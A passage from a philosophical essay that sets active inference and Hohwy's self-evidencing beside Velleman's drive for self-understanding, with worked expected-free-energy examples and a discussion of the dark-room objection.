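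She could sweep the footprint away, and her path would then look as she expects. But this would be a strange response to a possible burglar, and most people would check the locks instead. So the theory has to explain why people choose some ways of changing their observations over others, and how a prediction could move someone's arm at all.

### How a prediction moves the body

In active inference, the brain moves the body by sending predictions to the muscles, rather than the commands one might expect. *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* (Wiese, 2017) gives the example of a man who intends to pick up a pencil from the table in front of him. His brain predicts the sensations he would have if he were already reaching for it, including the sight of his arm stretching out and proprioceptive signals, which carry information about the body's position and movement. But his hand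 is still resting on the table, so the predicted signals differ from the ones that arrive.

In the spinal cord, this mismatch activates motor neurons, which contract the muscles. This is an ordinary reflex, like the one that makes a leg kick when a doctor taps the knee. As the arm moves, the signals from it come closer to the brain's prediction of what the movement should feel like, until the mismatch disappears and the hand is at the pencil.

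William James proposed something similar in 1890, when he argued that the idea of a movement's sensory effects directly produces the movement. Theories of this kind have two problems. People can imagine picking up a pencil without doing so, which suggests that the idea isn't enough. And if someone can see and feel that their hand is still, this should correct the idea that it is moving, before that idea can produce the movement.

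Wiese argues that active inference solves both problems by weighting signals according to their estimated reliability, or precision. In a simplified example, the man's brain predicts that his hand is 30 centimetres forward, while his senses place it at 0. If the brain weights the two equally, it will place his hand at 15 centimetres, and much of the prediction will be lost. If it gives the prediction nine times as much weight, the estimate will be 27 centimetres. So to act, the brain has to discount the evidence that he isn't yet moving. But the mismatch in the spinal cord must keep enough weight to drive the reflex. When he only imagines reaching, or watches somebody else reach, that mismatch gets little weight and his arm stays still.

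Some evidence suggests that people discount sensations in this way. In an experiment by Shergill and colleagues (2003), participants felt a force and tried to reproduce it. They pressed too hard when they used their own fingers, but were accurate when they used a joystick to control a robot. Wiese proposes that the brain gives less weight to touch while people press with their own fingers, so they have to press harder before they are confident that they have matched the force. People with schizophrenia overshoot less, and other evidence suggests that their brains may discount such sensations less.

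A rival theory is that the brain predicts the effects of its motor commands, and that predicted sensations feel weaker. This would also explain why people press too hard. But people who are moving are often also less sensitive to touches from an experimenter, which their brains couldn't have predicted from their own motor commands. This supports Wiese's view that the brain discounts sensations during movement whether or not it predicted them.

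Experiments on tickling are harder to interpret. Blakemore and colleagues (1999) found that people could tickle themselves more effectively when a robot delayed or disturbed their movements, as the rival theory predicts. Van Doorn and colleagues (2015) found no such effect when people were unaware of the disturbances. They suggested that the disturbances in the earlier experiment had made people pay attention to the touch. But when they told their own participants about the disturbances and asked them to look out for them, self-tickling didn't become stronger either. They proposed that looking for the disturbances had drawn attention away from the touch. Both explanations may be right, but if attention can account for either result, we need a separate way of measuring it before the experiments can strongly support active inference.

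### Whether action starts from a false belief

The man's brain predicts the sensations of a moving arm while his arm is still. These predictions are false at first, and they can come true only if the brain ignores the evidence against them. Metzinger (2017), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, concludes that initiating an action is "a functionally adequate form of self-deception". Nave, Deane and colleagues (2022), in *Expecting some Action*, similarly write that people misrepresent their own state when they begin to move.

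Wiese defends the narrower claim that the brain misrepresents how reliable its signals are, since it treats good evidence about the position of the hand as though it were poor. This is systematically useful, because without it the man couldn't move. Wiese leaves open whether the prediction that the arm is moving is itself a false belief. Someone who wants a cup of tea isn't mistaken just because he doesn't have one yet, and perhaps the prediction is like a desire in this respect. But in active inference, the same kind of state describes the body during perception and moves it during action, so we can't simply classify it as a desire.

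If the theory is correct, something in the man's nervous system probably represents his arm as moving before it moves. The reflex occurs only if the prediction conflicts with what he feels now. A prediction that his arm will move within the next half second would be true as long as the arm moved in time, but it wouldn't produce the reflex because it doesn't conflict with what he feels now.

It doesn't follow that *he* believes this. If we asked him where his hand was, he would correctly say that it was on the table. Wiese himself points out that this process happens in people's brains, usually unconsciously, and isn't something they carry out themselves. "Self-deception" is therefore a misleading name for it. The woman in the restaurant who thinks "I'll have the salad" differs from him because she consciously believes something about the future, and she isn't mistaken about the present.

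Metzinger also thinks that people "hallucinate" their goals, because they represent certain outcomes as valuable in themselves when nothing in the physical world has intrinsic value. The mechanism of movement doesn't support this claim about value, since the man's reflexes would carry his hand to the pencil in the same way whether or not the pencil was worth having.

### Planning by expected free energy

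So far, the theory explains how the man reaches for the pencil but not why he reaches for it rather than his cup. In active inference, agents choose between plans by considering what they would observe if they carried them out. They look for observations that would test their beliefs or fulfil their predictions, and *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* gives an example of each. Someone who thinks he can hear a train may open the window to find out whether he is right. Someone who predicts that he is travelling on the train, and finds that he isn't, may move around until he is.

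A plan's expected free energy combines these considerations into a single score, and agents tend to choose the plan with the lowest:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,p(o \mid C)\,\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[\,H[\,p(o \mid s)\,]\,\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here *π* is the plan and *q(o | π)* is what the agent predicts it would observe if it followed the plan. The preference prior, *p(o | C)*, is the part of the model that assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent acts to bring about. Risk is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty, or entropy *H*, that the agent would still have about its observations if it knew their hidden causes. It is high when observations reveal little about their causes.

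The man whose coffee has gone cold might have a preference prior that gives a warm mug a probability of 0.9 and a cold mug 0.1. If he leaves the mug on his desk, he expects only a 0.1 chance that it will be warm when he next picks it up, so this plan has a risk of 1.76 nats. He could also put it in a microwave that works nine times out of ten. His prediction would then match his preference, and the risk would be zero. Neither plan involves any ambiguity, since he can easily feel whether a mug is warm, so he chooses the plan with the lower risk and uses the microwave.

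Under this scoring, a microwave that never failed would have a risk of 0.11 nats, so the man should slightly prefer the unreliable one. This is odd, because most people would say that someone who wants warm coffee should prefer the microwave that always works. It happens because a plan scores best when its predicted outcomes have the same probabilities as the preferred ones, and his preference prior gives a cold mug a probability of 0.1. Modellers can make the effect as small as they like by giving the preferred outcome a probability close enough to 1.

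Ambiguity affects where the woman looks for more footprints. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of one below her window and has no preference about what she sees. A clear window would show her whether there is a footprint. Through a frosted window, she would see a dark patch half the time whether there was one or not. Both plans have zero risk, but the frosted window has an ambiguity of 0.69 nats, so she goes to the clear one. Nave and colleagues describe the same score as a balance between satisfying preferences and gaining information.

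An agent may also delay pursuing a goal because it needs information. Hohwy, in *Conscious self-evidencing*, suggests that an agent with little idea of where to find what it wants would often do better to explore first. The woman who has forgotten about the pharmacy does this when she stops and looks around for clues. Once an agent has chosen a plan, the observations it expects from the plan become predictions that its reflexes fulfil. Hohwy writes that it is as if the agent believed it was already carrying out the plan.

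Nave and colleagues note that expected free energy is a different quantity from free energy. A bacterium can respond to a shortage of glucose by breaking down its glycogen stores, without comparing possible futures, whereas a person can make a sandwich in the morning because she expects to be hungry in the afternoon. So even if every living thing keeps its free energy low, it doesn't follow that every living thing plans.

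### Preferences and ordinary predictions

Preference priors are probabilities that represent what an agent prefers rather than what it forecasts, although writers on active inference often call them expectations. The man who leaves his coffee on the desk predicts that it will be cold but prefers it warm. If he revised his preferences in the same way as his other beliefs, he would come to prefer cold coffee after finding it cold often enough. This doesn't happen in the theory because some predictions stay stable, so he removes the mismatch by acting rather than learning.

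In his 2026 book, Hohwy argues that reducing uncertainty is the fundamental outcome of action, and that the pursuit of utility emerges from it. This can't be right in the ordinary sense of "uncertainty". The man could be as certain that his mug was cold as that it was warm, and he microwaves it because his preference prior favours warmth. Hohwy's claim is more plausible if reducing uncertainty includes bringing about outcomes the agent's model already favours. But then those preferences explain much of what the agent does, and the theory still needs an account of where they come from.

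A living thing's preferences are partly for states that keep it alive. Nave and colleagues give the example of a brain that infers the body is too hot and makes it sweat. But the formula itself allows any preferences. This matters for the dark-room objection, which supporters of the theory often answer by appealing to preferences, and for artificial agents, whose designers can turn rewards into preference priors.

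### The whole model and the self-model

An agent that compares plans has to represent itself. To work out what would happen if he used the microwave, the man needs a model of the microwave and of what he can do. This self-model is the part of the agent's internal model that represents causes of its observations that originate within the agent. The "self" in "self-evidencing" is the whole internal model, which Hohwy identifies with the agent. In his 2026 book, he explains that the word refers in the first place to the way a model gains evidence for itself by explaining observations.

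The woman's whole model covers snow, burglars, her neighbours and herself. Her self-model covers things like her body, her habits and what she did last night. If she remembers taking the rubbish out after it started snowing, she can explain the footprint as her own, and it becomes evidence for her self-model as well as her whole model. If a burglar made it, her whole model can gain just as much support, but she learns very little about herself. An agent could therefore do a lot of self-evidencing by studying trains or the weather. Hohwy also applies self-evidencing to every self-organising system, conscious or not, so a system wouldn't need a self-model to do it.

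Agents that do have self-models can gather evidence for them by acting. Hohwy thinks people consolidate their selves in this way, and perhaps change them. For example, a man who thinks of himself as a swimmer may go to the pool every Tuesday partly because his self-model predicts that he will. When he goes, he gets more evidence that he is a swimmer. His belief about himself helps to produce the evidence for it, whereas the footprint would have been in the snow whatever the woman believed. This circle is still harmless as long as he actually swims. But if he can't remember whether he went last Tuesday, and concludes that he must have gone because he is a swimmer, he can't count last Tuesday as further evidence that he is one.

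## Where the two drives match and where they differ

*Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (Ratoff 2023) compares Velleman's theory with a view that predictive processing seems to imply. According to radical cognitivism, deciding what to do is a way of predicting what one will do, intentions and desires are kinds of belief, and a reason for doing something is a kind of evidence that one will do it.

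Suppose a woman is deciding how to spend her Saturday. On Ratoff's account, she considers what she could bring about and recalls that she has often gone out of her way to see her friends. This is evidence that she will do so again, so she concludes that she will see them, and this conclusion is her intention. She then works out that she will most likely get to them by catching the ten o'clock train, so she expects to catch it, and this expectation is her intention about the means. She never needs a desire that is anything more than a belief.

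Only some evidence about an agent's behaviour gives her a reason to act. If she has learned from experience that she offends her hosts at parties, this gives her no reason to offend the next one. Ratoff counts evidence as a reason only if it is about what she will do as an end or as a means to one, and only if it helps to bring that action about.

Velleman also identifies intentions with predictions and thinks that agents, by their nature, tend to do what they expect to do. But he treats desires as a separate kind of state, and he allows that desires can give people reasons that aren't evidence about what those people will do. Ratoff mentions the link with predictive processing in a footnote and argues for it at length in *How should predictive processors conceive of practical reason?* (2023). He doesn't use self-evidencing in his comparison with Velleman, so the comparison with Hohwy has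 to be reconstructed from the two literatures.

### What the two theories share

In both theories, an agent's expectation about itself helps cause the behaviour that confirms it. Acting and knowing oneself also serve a single aim in both, so an agent whose behaviour doesn't match its expectations can change either the behaviour or the expectations.

On Velleman's theory, the man who thinks of himself as a swimmer wants to know what he is doing on Tuesday evening, and he will know if he expects to go to the pool and then goes. Velleman explains in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* that an agent aims first of all to know what he is doing now, and that he achieves this mainly by knowing what he is about to do. On Hohwy's theory, the man goes partly because his self-model predicts that he will. If he watches television instead, both theories imply a mismatch between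 how he sees himself and what he does. He could remove it by going to the pool or by admitting that he isn't much of a swimmer any more.

The two accounts even use similar vocabulary. Metzinger describes bodily actions in active inference as "self-fulfilling motor fantasies", and Velleman calls intentions self-fulfilling expectations. Philosophers more often explain the man's trip to the pool by his desire for exercise and his belief that swimming would provide it. He may also expect to go, but on this view the expectation needn't help cause the trip.

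Velleman's side of the match depends on the claim that people who intend to do something believe they will do it. Yair Levy, in *Why Cognitivism?*, argues that nobody has given a good reason to accept this. One common argument is that people use the same words, such as "I'm going to pass the exam", to express an intention and to make a prediction. But an unprepared student might say this to reassure himself, and a five-year-old who says "I'm going to be prime minister" is expressing a wish. Levy adds that someone who announces an intention may lead his listeners to think he expects to succeed, even if that expectation is not part of the intention.

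Active inference doesn't settle this dispute. A weightlifter who doubts that he can lift the bar can still try. If the theory is right, his brain will still predict the sensations of lifting it, and those predictions will drive his muscles whether or not he believes he will succeed. Hohwy could therefore be right about how people move even if Velleman is wrong about what they intend.

### One motive or all of them

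For Velleman, the drive for self-understanding works alongside grief, hunger and everything else that moves people. In a passage Phil Clark quotes, Velleman compares this drive to efficiency. Nobody can pursue efficiency on its own, because there has to be something else to do efficiently. Someone who cooks dinner efficiently is still cooking because she wants dinner. Similarly, someone who closes the door against a draught does so because she wants to be warm, and the drive for self-understanding affects only how she goes about it.

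Supporters of predictive processing mean it to cover everything. In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy calls the minimization of prediction error "the only principle for the activity of the brain". In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum call this universality one of the theory's two main selling points, the other being that it parsimoniously explains everything by one process. In the theory, grief and hunger therefore have to be part of what the agent predicts or prefers, rather than separate forces that the drive to reduce error reinforces or opposes.

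Velleman's drive might still be a component of the predictive scheme. Suppose the man at the end of his day in the office could go straight home or stop for a drink. His ordinary motives favour the drink with a probability of 0.7, while his picture of himself as someone who goes straight home favours going home with a probability of 0.8. A modeller could build his preference prior by multiplying the two probabilities for each option and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Going home then gets 0.63 and the drink 0.37. If he can be sure of doing whichever he chooses, the risk of each plan is the surprisal of its outcome under this prior, which is 0.46 nats for going home and 1.00 for the drink, so he goes home. But if his ordinary motives favour the drink with a probability of 0.9, the drink gets 0.69 and he stops for it.

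This is close to what Velleman describes, since the man's view of himself decides what he does only when his other motives aren't too strong. But the drive for self-understanding corresponds to just one part of the preference prior, the 0.8. If the modeller changes it to 0.5, the man's view of himself will no longer influence what he does, and he will minimize expected free energy just as well as before. The mathematics of active inference can therefore represent Velleman's drive without implying that any agent has it.

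This translation is more natural for some versions of predictive processing than for others. Junker and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the optimistic version, agents believe that they will get what they need and act to make this true. In the other, agents compare plans using preferences that are separate from their forecasts. Friston's slogan "value is evidence", which Ratoff quotes, suggests that wanting something is not deeply different from believing it. Velleman thinks the two are deeply different, so his theory fits better with the version that has separate preferences. But predictive processing is less parsimonious if it needs both forecasts and preferences.

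### The person and the brain

The drive Velleman describes belongs to a person, whereas most of the processes that reduce prediction error go on in her brain without her knowledge. Velleman thinks the drive also works mostly unconsciously, so the contrast isn't simply between conscious and unconscious. As an example, Velleman (2014), in *Symposium on How We Get Along*, mentions a passage in which a philosopher's thoughts follow a psychological order rather than a logical one. The philosopher made sense to himself as he wrote, without paying attention to his own psychology.

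But the writer could presumably reread the passage and see why one thought led to the next. The woman in the restaurant can likewise say that she is having the salad because she wants a light lunch. The man reaching for a pencil can't report the signals his brain predicts from his arm, and they wouldn't help him explain why he wants the pencil.

The predictive theory has room for both kinds of expectation. Hohwy describes the brain's model as a hierarchy in which lower levels deal with rapid sensory changes and higher levels with regularities over longer periods. Predictions about the man's arm would belong near the bottom, and "I'm having the salad" somewhere near the top. However, "I'm having the salad because I want a light lunch" is a structured thought that combines several concepts, and supporters of the theory have done much less to explain such thoughts than to explain perception.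 Ratoff notes considerable scepticism about whether they can.

Ratoff stays neutral on whether the brain's "drive" to minimize prediction error is psychologically real or just shorthand for the fact that neural processes reduce error over time. Velleman can't be neutral about his own drive, because it has to add force to the woman's grief or take force away from the boy's wish to lie to his parents. If the brain's drive is only shorthand, it can't play this role.

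### Predicting and understanding

Suppose a woman has a tic that makes her jerk her head, and she has never found out why. She knows from experience that there is a 95 per cent chance of it in the next ten minutes. The tic then has a surprisal of 0.05 nats, while ten minutes without it would have a surprisal of 3.00 nats. If all she wanted was to avoid surprise about herself, she would prefer having the tic to not having it. But it makes no sense to her, and on Velleman's theory she isn't acting when it happens.

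*Velleman on the Work of Human Agency* (Schapiro 2014) describes a case in which a person could predict her behavior without understanding it, or the reverse. Tamar Schapiro imagines sitting down to grade a stack of papers and finding after an hour that she has only browsed the web, answered emails and shopped online. She might well have predicted this, but it would still be natural for her to say "I don't know what I've been doing!" If she had finished the grading instead, she might have been surprised at how efficiently she had worked, but she wouldn't have been puzzled about what she was doing. Schapiro doubted that Velleman had this kind of clarity about oneself in mind, but he replied that it was precisely what he meant.

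A supporter of predictive processing could answer that these examples use too thin a notion of prediction. Hohwy holds that minimizing prediction error is essentially inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. The best hypothesis has to fit with one's other beliefs, explain the evidence in detail and stay useful in the long run. On this view, the woman with the tic has a poor model of herself even if she can predict when it will happen.

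This reply has some merit. Suppose a man eats a biscuit at four o'clock on nine working days out of ten. He could explain this by habit, or by hunger, since he usually skips lunch. Both hypotheses give a probability of 0.9 that he eats a biscuit on an ordinary day, so ordinary days won't distinguish them. Then one day he has a large lunch and doesn't want a biscuit at four. Suppose the habit hypothesis still gives a probability of 0.9 that he eats one, while the hunger hypothesis gives 0.1 after a large lunch. His not eating one then has a surprisal of 2.30 nats under the habit hypothesis and only 0.11 under the hunger hypothesis. If he had thought the two equally likely, he should now think hunger nine times as likely as habit. Someone who tries to predict himself in varied circumstances will therefore tend to look for the causes of what he does.

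But this doesn't take him all the way to self-understanding in Velleman's sense. If his circumstances never changed, he would have no predictive reason to prefer hunger to habit. Also, the hypothesis that best predicts someone's behaviour needn't mention her motives. A neurologist might explain the woman's tic to her so well that she knew its cause and could predict it even better. Clark reports that, for Velleman, behaviour makes sense if one can understand it as the effect of one's "motives, habits, and other characteristics", and a neurological condition might count as a characteristic. Even so, she would not be jerking her head *because* doing so made sense to her. Velleman requires that an action's making sense help to bring it about, and an explanation after the event doesn't do that.

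Some philosophers doubt that active inference resembles the testing of explanations. Bruineberg (2017), in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, imagines standing under a shower that is far too hot. The best explanation of what he feels is that the shower is too hot, and any experiment he carries out will confirm it. If he cared only about finding the right hypothesis, he could stay where he was. The theory can explain why he gets out only if his model makes being scalded improbable, whatever the evidence. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, conclude that active inference is incompatible with the idea that the brain works like a scientist testing hypotheses. They also argue that what the theory calls inference is too weak to support that idea even for perception.

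Hohwy can reply that scientists also respond to error in two ways, by revising a hypothesis or by changing the samples they collect. But scientists change their samples to get better data, whereas the man in the shower wants his skin to be a different temperature. The example shows how much preferences contribute, because the man works out what is happening to him by inference to the best explanation but gets out because he prefers not to be scalded.

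Predicting and understanding also involve different kinds of reasons. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) contrasts predicting that you will lose a game with deciding to lose it. You might predict that you will lose because your opponent is better than you, which is evidence about what will happen. If you decide to lose, you act on something you see as a reason to lose, perhaps that your opponent is six and has had a bad day.

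Radical cognitivists have to say that the child's bad day is also evidence about what will happen. It might be, if you have a record of being kind to children. But a man who has always beaten children at games without mercy, and only now sees how much this upsets them, has a reason to lose but little evidence that he will. Ratoff might appeal to evidence of how other people behave, but this man has good grounds to think he isn't like them. Velleman has less trouble here, because the man's new concern for the child can make losing intelligible without first making it likely.

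### A principle that nothing violates

Velleman's drive is supposed to distinguish action from mere behaviour, such as a good cry from uncontrolled crying. Free energy minimization can't do this, because according to the free energy principle a grieving woman's body minimizes free energy during both. Hohwy intends self-evidencing to describe any self-organising thing that exists. He says it would make no sense to claim that only some organisms evolved it.

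If everything that keeps itself in existence minimizes free energy, then apparently no agent can fail to do so, and a standard that an agent can't fail to meet gives it no guidance about what to do. This is the main obstacle to basing Velleman's drive on the free energy principle. Similarly, a thrown stone follows the path described by the principle of least action, but it hasn't done well by following it, since it couldn't have followed any other.

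In *Self-Supervision, Normativity and the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Hohwy argues that the brain has to assess its own performance, because nobody labels its sensory input the way engineers label pictures of cats to train a program to recognise them. The brain can use free energy to do this. According to the free energy principle, any self-organising system that stays in roughly the same condition by exchanging energy or matter with its surroundings (a nonequilibrium steady state) must minimize its free energy. Hohwy concludes that the conditions for such a system's existence include a standard for how well it is doing.

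Hohwy therefore proposes that the principle should regulate more detailed theories of perception and action. A theory that conforms to it will describe a system that can supervise itself. He counts this as a good reason to believe the principle for anyone who thinks that explaining self-supervision is a fundamental task.

His answer succeeds in one respect. The woman who overreacts to the footprint has more free energy than she needs to, but the principle allows for such mistakes because it concerns only the long-run average. In his 2026 book, Hohwy says that people are sometimes "accumulating more error than success" and that a self-evidencing agent can fail miserably.

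A nervous system has no direct access to the conditions in which its body can survive, so it has to estimate them. As Bruineberg describes, the theory assumes that these estimates are usually good enough, as when a lizard expects to be warm and looks for a sunny rock in the morning. This assumption allows for another kind of failure, because a person whose brain expected a body temperature of 10°C could have very little prediction error while dying of cold.

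Organisms can do better or worse by these measures, but it doesn't follow that the measures give them reasons. Bruineberg points out that the free energy principle moves from a descriptive statement, that living systems survive for long periods, to a prescriptive one, that they must minimize their free energy. This "must" states a condition for survival. A bridge must also support its own weight to stay up, but it has no aims, and nobody thinks it has a reason to stay up. Katsafanas's Success premise derives standards from aims, so to use it, Hohwy would have to show that an organism aims at low free energy, not merely that it couldn't survive without it.

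Even if organisms do have this aim, it can conflict with Velleman's. A prisoner on hunger strike may understand exactly what she is doing and why, and so do well by the standard of self-understanding, while every day her body moves further from the conditions that keep it alive. A modeller could remove the conflict by putting her political cause into her preference prior, so that going without food would score well. But Hohwy's argument derives its standard from the conditions for her existence, and her cause doesn't follow from those conditions.

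Daniel Williams makes a more general criticism in *Is the Brain an Organ for Free Energy Minimisation?* (2022). He distinguishes two claims based on the free energy principle. The first is that we can describe any self-organising system as minimising free energy, which is plausible but implies nothing important about how brains work. The second is that self-organising systems keep themselves in existence *by* minimising free energy. If true, this would reveal a great deal about brains, but it isn't a condition for existing, since a system might maintain itself in some other way. Williams argues that people equivocate between the two claims when they say that the principle both holds of everything that exists and explains how the brain works.

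Hohwy had already acknowledged in *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* that the principle may seem either too ambitious or too trivial to take seriously. He also called it "hostage to empirical fortune" there, whereas in his 2026 book he treats it as something that observation can't confirm. The later position makes the principle harder to refute but strengthens Williams's criticism. If no observation of a brain could count against the principle, it is hard to see how the principle alone could explain why brains work one way and not another.

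A dispute about Markov blankets raises a similar problem. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates the variables inside it from those outside. Someone who knew the blanket's state would learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle confuse this tool for simplifying statistical models with a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Hohwy's account of self-evidencing needs a boundary between the brain, which gathers the evidence, and the world that the evidence is about. If that boundary depends on how someone chooses to model the situation, so does the answer to whose free energy is too high. Hohwy thinks that published replies, some of which he co-wrote, deal with this and similar criticisms.

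Kathryn Nave develops a different objection in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). According to the New Books Network's summary, the free energy framework extends cybernetics, an older tradition that explains the purposive behaviour of both guided missiles and animals by feedback that keeps a system stable when something disturbs it. Nave argues that this approach can't explain living organisms. She works in the enactivist tradition, which emphasises that an organism has to keep rebuilding itself from materials it takes in, or die. Things can therefore go well or badly for an organism, whereas a missile has nothing at stake in hitting its target.

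PhilEvents' *ISPSM Double book symposium* announces an online symposium on Nave's and Hohwy's books, arranged by the International Society for the Philosophy of the Sciences of the Mind for 12 May 2026. It presents the books as opposite answers to whether the free energy principle can help us understand what sort of being we are. It lists as a topic whether the norms that govern our grip on the world are biological (about staying alive) or epistemic (about getting things right). Velleman would have difficulty using either kind. Biological norms apply to bacteria, which aren't agents in his sense. Epistemic norms apply to beliefs about the weather as much as to beliefs about oneself, and someone could satisfy them without doing anything she had made sense of in advance.

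A less ambitious way to connect the theories is to set aside the claim that norms follow from existence, and claim instead that human brains happen to have detailed models of their owners' motives, and that people tend to change their behaviour when it doesn't fit these models. Only some creatures would have this drive, and people could satisfy it more or less well. This fits Velleman's suggestion that the drive for self-understanding is a by-product of curiosity and self-awareness. But it is an empirical claim, so the free energy principle can't make it true, and it needs support from experiments like the ones on anger and self-description.

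### Whether an agent could decline the aim

Enoch's objection about shmactions rests on the idea that a person may not care whether she is an agent. If Velleman tells her that what she does isn't action unless it aims at self-understanding, she can ask why that should matter to her.

This objection might seem not to apply to an aim that came with existence. The shmagent can decline to be an agent, but she has to exist to decline anything. If everything that exists is self-evidencing, then she is too, however she behaves.

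However, some people don't care whether they go on existing. If Enoch's shmagent can ask why she should be an agent, these people can ask why they should do what keeps them existing. An inescapable aim may also fail to give anyone a reason to pursue it. Suppose a man is under a spell that makes him play chess for the rest of his life. He can't help trying for checkmate, but he may still wonder whether there is any point in it, and telling him that he can't stop doesn't answer that question.

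A constitutivist like Velleman can reply that anyone who asks whether she has a reason to be an agent is already deliberating. If deliberating involves the aim of self-understanding, she has that aim while she asks, and she is looking for the kind of answer that agency provides. This may not persuade Enoch, who could say that she still needs a reason to go along with the aim, but it does connect the aim with her question. Someone who starts from existence can't give this reply, because a tree exists without asking for reasons. Tying the aim to existence makes it harder to escape, but also makes it less clear why someone looking for reasons should pay attention to it.

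### What each theory implies about morality

Velleman thinks the drive for self-understanding leads, indirectly, towards morality. What it makes sense for one person to do depends on what others are doing. Standing behind a counter waiting for customers, for example, makes sense only where people know about shops. Velleman argues that the members of a community therefore have to develop shared scenarios, like a troupe of improvising actors. These scenarios make up a way of life, and he expects the demands of improvising together to give it the shape of a morality.

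He explains values in a similar way. Something is funny if it makes sense to laugh at it, and admirable if it makes sense to admire it. A drunk man's laughter at a feeble joke may make sense because he is drunk, but the joke is funny only if laughing at it makes sense apart from things like drink, which affect many of his responses in predictable ways.

Velleman's argument about morality does not prove that everyone has reason to be moral. According to Clark, Velleman claims that groups whose members make sense to one another will develop ways of getting along that have a moral cast "in the very long run". Clark observes that this could happen even if all reasons depended on what particular people wanted, because the pressure to be intelligible might gradually change what they want. Rigid caste systems are a further difficulty for the argument, since everyone in one may know exactly what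 to do and what to expect from everyone else. Velleman could say that such systems become harder to make sense of over time, but people have lived under some of them for centuries.

In his 2026 book, Hohwy considers whether the theory of self-evidencing is inherently egotistical, given its focus on the self. He argues that value and ethics cannot arise inherently from self-evidencing, although the theory has a place for them, and he emphasises the role of democratic discourse. We would expect this limit if "self" refers to a whole model of the world. A miser who hoards his money gains as much evidence for his model as a generous woman who gives hers away, because each acts as their model predicts.

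If Ratoff is right about what predictive processing implies, however, it may have more to do with morality than Hohwy thinks. Ratoff claims that radical cognitivism gives people some reasons to be moral whatever they desire. He thinks people have evidence, from their own history and other people's, that they act for the sake of their own and others' well-being and autonomy, and that this evidence gives them reasons to do so again. But by the same reasoning, a man who has spent his life among thieves would have evidence that he steals, and so some reason to go on stealing. Velleman faces a version of this problem, since stealing may make perfect sense to a thief. His answer depends on the thief also needing to make sense to the people he has to live with, but self-evidencing does not require an agent to be intelligible to anyone else.

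## Why a surprise-minimizing creature does not stay in a dark room

The dark-room objection is that people and animals seem to be doing something other than minimizing surprise. If they acted to keep surprisal low, they should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, because they could predict everything they would see and hear. But they go out, explore and play, and an animal that stayed in an empty room would starve.

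*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem through a conversation between a physicist (Karl Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Thornton imagines arriving at a football ground and finding the players running round the edge of the pitch. This would be surprising at a football match but not at an athletics meeting, so how surprised he is depends on how he interprets what he sees. He then presents a dilemma. If agents don't interpret their sensory input, and the probability of an input is just how often it occurs, they can best avoid surprise by finding the nearest dark room. If they can interpret their input in any way, they needn't go to the dark room, but then any behaviour counts as minimizing surprise and the theory is true by definition.

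Sims, in *The Problems with Prediction*, divides the objection into three problems. The first is why agents don't try to avoid stimulation altogether. Supporters of the theory usually answer that each creature expects the conditions of its own niche, but then they have to explain what determines the niche. The second is how an agent that acts only to avoid surprise could explore, play or take advantage of unexpected luck. The third is that the theory may have no empirical content if supporters explain all this by attributing to agents whatever expectations fit their behaviour.

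### What people do in an empty room

In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) tested people in conditions similar to the dark room, but with light. Participants put away their phones and other belongings and sat alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. About half rated their enjoyment at or below the midpoint of the scale. In a version that people did at home, those who just thought rated their enjoyment at 3.20 out of 9 on average, compared with 6.87 for those who could read, listen to music or browse the web.

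In another of these studies, participants felt an electric shock and said how much they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the same shock. Among those who had said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man gave himself 190 shocks.

That is 18 of 42 people, so most never pressed the button. Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, add that only 17 per cent gave themselves more than two shocks. A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent almost all of the 15 minutes thinking. This makes it doubtful that they found their own thoughts worse than the shock.

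*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports four similar experiments with 254 people. In the first, 62 of 70 participants shocked themselves. They could choose mild, familiar, strong or random shocks, and most tried every kind, although a mild one would have been enough to distract them from thinking. In other experiments, people shocked themselves even when the researchers helped them think pleasant thoughts. Eder and colleagues suggest that many participants were curious about the shocks and their own reactions to them.

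Predictive processing can accommodate curiosity, but the participants in the 2014 study had already felt the shock, so they had little to learn about it. A theory of action still has to explain why so many people in a quiet, predictable room chose to give themselves an unpleasant sensation.

### The room and the orchard

The simplest version of the objection confuses two quantities. Suppose an agent can spend the day in a dark room or in an orchard. In the room it always observes "dark". In the orchard it observes "fed" with probability 0.8 and "hungry" with probability 0.2. One quantity is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the agent's observations, which is 0 nats in the room and 0.50 nats in the orchard. An agent that minimized this entropy would stay in the room.

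The other quantity is how far the agent's observations would be from those it prefers. Suppose its preference prior gives 0.90 to fed and 0.05 each to hungry and dark. The divergence is then

$$\text{room: } \ln\frac{1}{0.05} = 3.00 \qquad \text{orchard: } 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05} = 0.18$$

Each observation tells the agent exactly what state it is in, so there is no ambiguity, and this divergence is the whole of its expected free energy. It therefore leaves the room. But if we swap the preferences for fed and dark, it stays:

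| | Unpredictability | Divergence if it prefers fed | Divergence if it prefers dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0 | 3.00 | 0.11 |
| Orchard | 0.50 | 0.18 | 2.50 |

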